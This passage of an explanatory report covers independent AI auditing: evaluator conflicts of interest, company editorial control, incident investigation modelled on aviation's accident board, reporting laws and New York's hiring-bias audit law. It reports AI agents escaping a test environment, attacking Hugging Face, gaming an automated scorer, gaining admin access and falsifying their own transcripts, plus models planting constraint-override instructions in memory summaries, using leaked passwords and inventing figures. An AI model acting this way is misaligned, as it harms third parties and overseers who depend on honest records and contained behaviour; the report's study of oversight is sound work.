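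METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI during its summer inquiry into how OpenAI's agents came to attack the website Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is about 0.6 per cent of the $71 million, so METR could have paid. Its dependence on OpenAI for access seems a bigger worry. OpenAI also had to supply the agents' records and let METR query its services unusually fast, and METR could not have bought either from anyone else.

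In a rare admission, METR explains in a footnote to the same report that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" as the investigators drafted, edited and redacted the report, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

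The admission is to METR's credit, and most auditors would not have made it. It also shows that an auditor can refuse every fee and still feel the pressure that *r* × *F* describes. METR's motive was partly public-spirited, since a report that frightened companies away could leave the public knowing less about the next incident. But readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter. If every investigator softens a report a little to protect access for the next one, the public will consistently underestimate how bad incidents are.

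But at least one auditor has kept its client after an adverse report. In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of an Anthropic report on the risks of its AI speeding up AI research (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before.

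Anthropic may even have gained from the criticism, because the public has little reason to believe an auditor that never disagrees with the company it audits. But METR was criticizing an argument in a published document. A finding that could delay a profitable model or lead to a lawsuit would be a harder test of Anthropic's tolerance for criticism.

### Personal ties in a small field

Some critics object more to METR's personal and professional ties to AI companies than to its funding. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also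 left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and argues that under such rules METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

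AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluate their models. This is true and explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make an evaluator who is friends with the developer's staff impartial.

A rule that disqualified every organization whose staff have friends or former colleagues at a developer might leave nobody to do the audits. A narrower rule could keep particular people off particular cases. For example, METR could investigate OpenAI with a team whose members have no partner or close friend there and haven't recently worked there, and list any weaker ties in the report. A second team from another field, such as aviation safety, could review the draft for signs of excessive sympathy toward OpenAI without repeating the technical work.

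Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because even an evaluator with no social ties to Anthropic would have to leave if Anthropic ended the arrangement. But the evaluator can still be useful until then. METR's review in May, for example, gave the public reasons to doubt a conclusion Anthropic had reached about its own risks.

### Who decides what the public can read

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. On 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been asking evaluators for significant control over what they could publish.

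According to those sources, the companies feared that evaluators who worked inside one developer could carry its secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

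Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

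Anthropic's exception is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. New evaluators may well make more mistakes, but the company could correct those by sending comments or publishing a reply. A right of approval also lets it block correct findings. New evaluators are the least able to resist this, because they have no record of published criticism to point to and the most to gain from being invited back.

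OpenAI's position is easier to defend, though a lot depends on what counts as confidential. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information that companies most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. For example, if the vendor of the hiring software treats its training data as a trade secret, the auditor might have to publish the gap between men and women without explaining its cause. Buyers would learn that the tool was unfair, but couldn't tell whether the vendor's next product had the same fault.

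METR's work in 2026 shows that the terms can vary a good deal, even for one evaluator.

| Arrangement | The company's power over the public report |
|---|---|
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | Could remove any non-public information and comment on the draft |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Could withhold non-public evidence, but had no editorial control |
| Anthropic's work with new evaluators | Can review and approve reports |
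| METR's team inside Anthropic | No veto |

METR could always describe the general scope and terms of its inquiry at OpenAI, but OpenAI could remove other non-public information. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the rest. It also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of some passages in response to OpenAI's comments.

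The *Frontier Risk Report* examined the danger that AI agents used inside AI companies might intentionally cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review confidential evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one for the public. Each company could decide which of its confidential evidence METR disclosed, but METR (2026) stated that the companies had no editorial control. A company could therefore keep a figure secret without being able to soften the conclusion METR drew from it.

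One remaining weakness was that any company could leave before publication and have METR treat it as if it had never taken part, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary of the exercise. All four companies stayed, but if one with bad results had left, readers would have seen only the companies with better ones. A permanent scheme should at least name any company that leaves.

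Both reports open with a statement about redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Such a statement is easy to include and useful, because readers who find it missing or qualified know to be suspicious. It works only if the evaluator secures the right to publish it before the work begins. It also covers missing facts, not changes of tone, so it would not have revealed the judgement calls METR described in its footnote.

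*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has a six-member team inside Anthropic that can publish without a company veto. The team's first adverse report will test that freedom better than any announcement. By granting it to METR, Anthropic has also weakened the case for denying it to others, since a company can evidently protect its secrets without a right to approve conclusions.

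### Political pressure on government evaluators

A public testing institute needs no fees from developers, and no developer can hire away the whole institute. But somebody still appoints its director, sets its budget and can tell its staff what to do. In the model, *F* here stands for the institute's funding and its officials' careers, and *r* is the chance that a politically awkward finding will endanger them.

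The American institute, CAISSI, is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. But an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, citing unnamed sources, said its officials were asked to report informally to the White House. The story does not establish that anyone changed a test or suppressed a result. An informal arrangement is still worrying because it may leave no record of who asked for what, so if a report on a dangerous model came out late or in milder language, an outsider would find it hard to learn why.

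The White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself, Curi reports. An institute that found voluntary testing inadequate would therefore be criticizing its superiors' policy as well as a company's product. A different government might want alarming results to justify new controls. The public needs to know that the testers would have reported the same thing under another administration.

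Public evaluators can depend on companies too. The British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements, so each has a reason to avoid upsetting a developer whose next model it wants to test. Their staff can also leave for much better-paid jobs at the companies they test.

The separate status and funding of the National Transportation Safety Board offer a partial answer. A law could give an AI institute similar protection, with a fixed-term director, a multi-year budget and a duty to publish results by a deadline. It could also require the institute to record every request from ministers or their staff about a particular evaluation. A determined government could still appoint loyalists, but officials would have to interfere in the open.

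### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main proposals weakens some of a company's influence and leaves the rest in place.

| Remedy | Influence it weakens | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fees | Choice of auditor, access, jobs |
| Assignment by a regulator | Choice of auditor, hope of a renewed contract | Jobs, editing, other business |
| Cooling-off periods | Jobs | Fees, friendships |
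| Bans on other business | Consulting and joint sales | The audit fee itself |
| Full report to a regulator, summary to the public | Editing | Anything that happens before the auditor writes the report |

Under pooled funding, every developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue or its spending on computing. The fund would pay auditors a fixed fee whatever they found. The fee has to be high enough to cover thorough work, or auditors will save money by testing less. The fund also has to be run by someone other than the developers. If five companies supply the money and control the fund's board, they can still withhold money from an auditor they all dislike, and an auditor that criticizes the whole industry would be most at risk.

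Assignment by a regulator has the best evidence behind it, from the Gujarat study, but it needs a law that obliges the company to accept the assigned auditor. The regulator could match skills first and then draw lots among the qualified firms that have no conflict of interest. With only two or three such firms, each will audit the same developer often, so the regulator should make clear that the developer's complaints won't affect the next draw. Assignment would also shift some of the pressure to the regulator, which companies and politicians can lobby.

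A cooling-off period stops an auditor from negotiating for a job with the company she is judging. It also has to cover people who move from a developer to an auditor, since a former employee may go easy on colleagues or on decisions she helped to make. The loss of expertise is greatest in a small field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people can lead an audit of a frontier model and ten of them move between developers and auditors each year. A one-year ban on working with the former employer would keep a fifth of the 50 away from the systems they know best. Banning them only from cases that involve that employer would lose less expertise than banning them from all audits.

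Banning auditors from doing other business with the companies they audit would force a firm like Accenture to choose between evaluating Claude and selling services based on it. Some large firms would choose the sales, and the pool of auditors would shrink. A total ban would also be impractical, because almost any professional firm may use one of the leading models in its daily work. A workable rule could follow financial auditing, which lets an auditor buy a client's products on ordinary terms but not go into business with the client.

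If the auditor sends her full report to a regulator and publishes a summary, the company can protect real secrets without controlling who learns about a fault. The regulator can compare the two versions and object if the summary is misleading. In the OpenAI inquiry, an official could have read all 100 or so extracts from the agents' reasoning and judged whether the 30 that OpenAI allowed gave a fair picture. But the regulator needs staff who can understand the full report, a secure place to store it and the power to act on it. The public also has to trust the government instead of the company.

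In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that a deeper problem with confidential assessment is that the field cannot develop safety standards from judgements nobody else can examine. Research on how people might lose control of AI is still young and has no settled methods for measuring the risk. Companies seldom make standard, precise claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Evaluators therefore rely heavily on their own judgement. Cotra took part in METR's OpenAI inquiry, so this warning about relying on evaluators' word comes from an insider. A financial auditor can write one page because other accountants know what work the rules required. Until AI auditors have rules like that, a public summary needs to include enough of the evidence for a researcher who disagrees to show where the auditor went wrong.

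## Investigating after something has gone wrong

Audits don't find every fault, so somebody has to investigate when an AI system does harm. By then the company has even more reason to control what outsiders see, because their findings could lead to lawsuits or new laws. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the model for Shneiderman's algorithm safety board, investigates an accident whether or not the airline or the manufacturer wants it to.

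### How an accident board works

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but the National Transportation Safety Board still investigated. Airlines must notify the board at once of any accident that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. They must also report certain dangerous events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody was hurt.

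The airline then has to preserve the wreckage, recorders and documents until investigators take charge of them. But in the Alaska case, the cockpit voice recorder overwrote the sound of the blowout, because it kept only the latest two hours and nobody switched it off in time.

If a company won't hand something over, the board can subpoena it. The board can also question employees and hire outside experts, as two lawyers explain in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency*.

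The board invites the firms that built and operated the aircraft to take part, because their engineers know it best. The firms help collect facts and may propose conclusions, but the board keeps their lawyers and insurers out and writes the analysis itself. Participants may not release information about the case without permission. When Boeing discussed unpublished details with reporters in June 2024, the board cut off the company's access to the investigation's files and said it would subpoena any records it needed.

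When an investigation ends, the board publishes its evidence and a report on the probable cause. In June 2025 it concluded that Boeing's factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts. Boeing could not produce any record of the removal. The board traced the error to Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise the workers adequately, and also criticized how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had planned its audits of Boeing.

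The board can't enforce its recommendations. In 2018 it asked the FAA to require voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, including on aircraft already in service. Five years later the FAA proposed the rule for new aircraft only. Congress ordered airlines to fit the recorders to existing aircraft in May 2024, four months after the Alaska recording was lost. The Department of Transportation must at least answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, so officials who reject one have to explain why in public.

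### Why the board does not assign blame

The board investigates accidents without assigning blame, and American law bars anyone suing for damages from using its report as evidence. People talk more freely when their answers will not decide a lawsuit. A search for someone to blame also tends to stop at whoever made the last mistake. In the Alaska case that might have been a mechanic, but firing the mechanic would not have fixed Boeing's training.

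Companies can still be held responsible under this arrangement. Passengers can sue and use much of the underlying factual evidence, the FAA can impose fines, and prosecutors can bring charges. Witnesses may not be fully candid, since they may still worry about those other cases. But an engineer who knew that a chatbot was lying to job applicants could tell investigators, rather than the applicants' lawyers, why nobody fixed it.

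### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, coordinating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized.

OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

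No government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. These advisers were second parties because they were paid contractors. OpenAI also invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

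#### Questions and dates

On 29 July the three investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. In an earlier proposal, METR had suggested questions much like the first six, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

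The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour. The investigators were also not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. A week after the agreement, OpenAI staff disclosed at a security conference that agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

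#### Evidence

The original plan allowed two days on site. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. When they asked how OpenAI had built this collection and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice in August. By the end they had spent six days there and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

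They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each set of data. To check for missing data, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board, although many transcripts had small gaps. This was a sensible check, and any auditor who relies on evidence supplied by a company could copy it.

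They never got to run the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This kept the model safe, but nobody could test whether it would attack again under slightly different instructions.

#### Analysis

Many of the transcripts were millions of words long. If they averaged 1.5 million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or some 70 years of full-time work, to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

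The agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two collections of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the agents had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The investigators did most of this work with GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

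### How the terms compare with an accident board's

| | NTSB | Inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The board acts under its own legal powers | OpenAI invited the investigators |
| Questions | Anything that bears on the cause | Seven agreed questions |
| Period | As far back as the evidence leads | Dates set by OpenAI |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site over three visits |
| Documents | Companies must preserve them, and the board can subpoena them | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI supplied |
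| Physical evidence or model | The board can examine and test the wreckage | Nobody could run the main model |
| Witnesses | The board can compel testimony | Nine researchers agreed to talk |
| Analysis | The board's staff | Largely AI agents, with some checks by people |
| Money | Public funds | No fee, but about $400,000 in free credits |
| Publication | The board decides, within legal limits on trade secrets | OpenAI could remove non-public information and capped raw quotations of the agents' reasoning at 30 |
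| Remedies | Public recommendations | Outside the agreed scope |

Critics say no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. OpenAI chose the dates, approved the questions and could refuse to invite anyone next time, yet still got credit for openness. The critics also say that three people had too little time and that the agreement excluded the most important questions.

The investigators acknowledge most of these limits. They reply that bringing in outsiders while OpenAI was still investigating was very valuable, and that OpenAI widened their access when they asked. They stand by their conclusions, though they admit that concern for future access affected some of their judgement calls.

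Their inquiry did correct many news reports, which had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company writing its own report might not have examined so closely what its agents were trying to do, and OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail, as the newsletter Platformer pointed out.

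But the extra visits also support the critics' case. The investigators say the visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have received a worse account and might never have known. The final report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

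### When the records themselves are false

The agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. Shneiderman's flight recorder for algorithms would therefore have to withstand interference from the system it records, a problem that aircraft investigators do not have.

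Someone might alter a record after it was made. An audit trail can reveal this if each entry carries a hash, like the one that identifies an audited model. The hash of entry *i* also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash*ᵢ* = H(entry*ᵢ*, hash*ᵢ*₋₁)

If someone rewrites entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The company can send the latest hash to an outside body every hour. An investigator can then recalculate the hashes and compare them with the ones that body received.

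A chain of hashes can't show that an entry was false when it was written. To detect that, the investigator needs a second record made somewhere the AI system can't reach, such as a separate machine's log of all traffic leaving the test environment. The victim may also have records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own evidence, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigator can compare such records with the original log and examine any disagreements.

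Giving an outside body a copy of the records within hours also leaves less time for people or AI agents to tamper with them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way but could not rule it out.

### When a company has to report an incident

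Investigators can't secure evidence from an incident they haven't heard about, so a reporting rule has to specify who reports, to whom, how soon, and how serious an event must be to require a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and adds other choices, including whether reporters can stay anonymous and what the recipient does with a report. It also considers how mandatory reports above a threshold can work alongside voluntary ones.

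The reporting threshold is the hardest of these choices. If it is too low, officials may receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook the serious ones. If it is too high, they hear only about disasters and learn nothing from near misses.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a high threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

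- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines around more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

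The Hugging Face attack did not trigger this duty, as Goyal and colleagues note. It injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to applying, but the agents acted during an evaluation, and those that discussed falsifying records did so to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. A lawyer could argue that the evaluation was meant to test hacking rather than deception, but would still have to show that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

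Europe's rules also left a gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But when OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own messages, the incident did not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it.

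Aviation offers a better test for which events to report. A fire in flight must be reported even if the crew puts it out, because the next crew may not be able to. An AI rule could similarly require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment, enters another company's systems or falsifies its own records, regardless of the damage. Such events are common enough to study. METR's review of four developers earlier in 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

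A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also favours companies that monitor their systems badly. OpenAI could not have reported the attack while it was happening, because it did not know about it. Companies should therefore have a duty to monitor as well as to report, and the authority should accept reports from victims. Hugging Face could have alerted an investigator before OpenAI knew about the attack.

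### OpenAI's voluntary reports

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how to track, investigate and disclose cases in which the company's models behave in ways it did not intend. The framework is voluntary and separate from the company's procedure for "critical safety incidents", which its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers. OpenAI released six reports with the new framework, all about unreleased research models or training runs.

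In one incident described in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), a model added unauthorized instructions, including some to disregard its constraints, to the summaries it wrote to keep track of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another incident, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to a data service, found one and used it to look for company earnings. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up.

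None of this caused the deaths or injuries that most of California's triggers require, so voluntary reports can reveal dangers that the law doesn't cover. Other developers can then check whether their own models behave the same way. OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves".

The framework meets that standard only in part, because OpenAI still decides what to publish. An outsider who reads six reports can't tell whether they cover the worst cases or the least embarrassing ones. Aviation's voluntary reporting system guards against this because pilots and mechanics send their reports to NASA, not to their employer.

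OpenAI could let an outside reviewer sample its internal list of incidents. Suppose the list contained 206 cases and the company had published six. If the reviewer read a random 60 of the 200 unpublished cases and found none that met the company's criteria for publication, she could be 95 per cent confident that at most about ten of the 200, or 5 per cent, did. The check would still miss incidents that OpenAI's monitoring had not caught.

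### Finding the root cause

When a model is reported to have invented earnings figures, someone still has to find out why. On 28 July, the day before it agreed its terms with OpenAI, METR called on developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst incidents. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

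The inquiry at OpenAI was the narrower kind. A full one would examine whether the misbehaviour appeared suddenly, whether particular parts of the training rewarded it, and whether the planned fixes would remove its cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes.

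METR also suggests an experiment called ablation. The developer trains one copy of a model with a suspect set of tasks and another without it. If the first copy cheats in 30 per cent of tests and the second in 5 per cent, those tasks probably caused most of the cheating. Such a result is much stronger evidence than the model's own explanation of why it cheated. Retraining the model is expensive, but a smaller model or a shorter training run might be enough to test the idea.

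Only the developer can supply this kind of access, and it may be reluctant to pay for an experiment that could show its own training was at fault. METR also has an interest in the proposal, since it would be a likely choice to run the investigations. But its list of what investigators need is sound regardless of who investigates.

### An accident board for AI

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams reports that the investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could open a case only after a clear trigger and would have to limit the investigation to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and a single agency would lead so that a company didn't face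 several investigations at once.

Congress has so far relied on letters. In a September letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, and requested a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and told it that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, according to the privacy association IAPP. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but they have no permanent team of engineers who could examine a model. They also hold hearings partly to assign blame, which makes it harder to get the frank testimony an accident board depends on.

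A new board would need triggers narrow enough to keep its caseload manageable. It should be able to follow the evidence beyond the incident's dates. If it had to stop at 13 July, as METR did, it would miss the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It would also need the power to order a developer to preserve a model in a form investigators can run.

Even a well-designed board would struggle with harms that don't look like accidents. If the supermarket's hiring software wrongly rejects a few hundred women a year across many branches, no single rejection would trigger an investigation. The board would need authority to open a case when complaints or audit results show a pattern, much as the NTSB can study a type of accident across many crashes. Somebody would also have to collect the complaints, because a rejected applicant can't know about the others.

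## Laws that require outside checks and what they have produced

In July 2023, Local Law 144 made New York City the first government in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city also has an office that takes complaints about hiring software. Weeks after the city's audit requirement began, the European Union's Digital Services Act started requiring yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws have been in effect long enough to have a track record. Most other AI audit requirements are newer, are not yet in effect, or exist only as bills and promises.

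### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion in the city. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants about the tool.

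The duty falls on the supermarket chain that uses the software rather than the vendor that built it, because the city can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that this makes a good audit harder. Neither the employer nor the auditor it hires can usually see the vendor's model or training data.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

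impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose an employer's tool handles 1,000 applications.

| Group | Applicants | Interviews | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 112 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

The ratio would be 0.88 if the auditor compared only men with women, and 0.86 if she compared only black applicants with white ones. Both are above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, so the tool's treatment of black women shows up only when she combines sex and race. But the city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

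For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap in interview rates. The supermarket interviews only about a quarter of its applicants, so the scores that decide who gets an interview are well above the median. If 54 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.85, even though women's interview rate is only 0.70 times men's.

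*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, how she gets access to the algorithm, or how she should interpret the results. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the law imposes no further duty on an employer whose audit reveals a disparity. It relies instead on embarrassment, on applicants avoiding unfair employers, and on the risk of a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

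### Employers decide whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Two supermarket chains could therefore use identical software, but only the one that tells its managers to rely mainly on the score would need an audit. The other tells them to consider several factors and give the score no more weight than any of the rest. An outsider can't see how either chain weighs the score, and a busy manager at the second chain may follow it just as closely as one at the first.

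*Null Compliance* examined how employers were using this freedom. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University were recruited to act as job seekers. They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
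|---|---|---|---|
| With a New York City job open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without one | 124 | 4 | 1 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules, and some may have hidden the report. The public can therefore count only the employers that obey, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

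The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates and dates from the law's first months, so it may not represent shops or warehouses, or later compliance. But there are signs that more time would not have fixed the problem. Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.80.

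An employer's lawyer might well advise against publishing a ratio of 0.70, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in court. The fine for not publishing is between $500 and $1,500 a day for each violation, but the law doesn't make clear whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. If it means one tool, an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year per tool. With a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the expected cost of that maximum fine is about $5,500.

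### The State Comptroller checks the checkers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to try to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one call, the helpline told the caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department had never looked into why it received so few complaints.

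The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but made little use of either.

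Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and several could belong to the same company. But all 32 companies had at least published something. If even their audits had this many apparent faults, the department had little reason to believe that the majority of companies, which had published nothing, were complying.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so gains from stricter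 enforcement, say the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave the department no such power.

The department has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has increased the department's budget and staff. The department has a new research division for data-heavy investigations, and the commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Levine emphasized enforcing existing city laws in a speech that The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October. City of New York's *Local Law 25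 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

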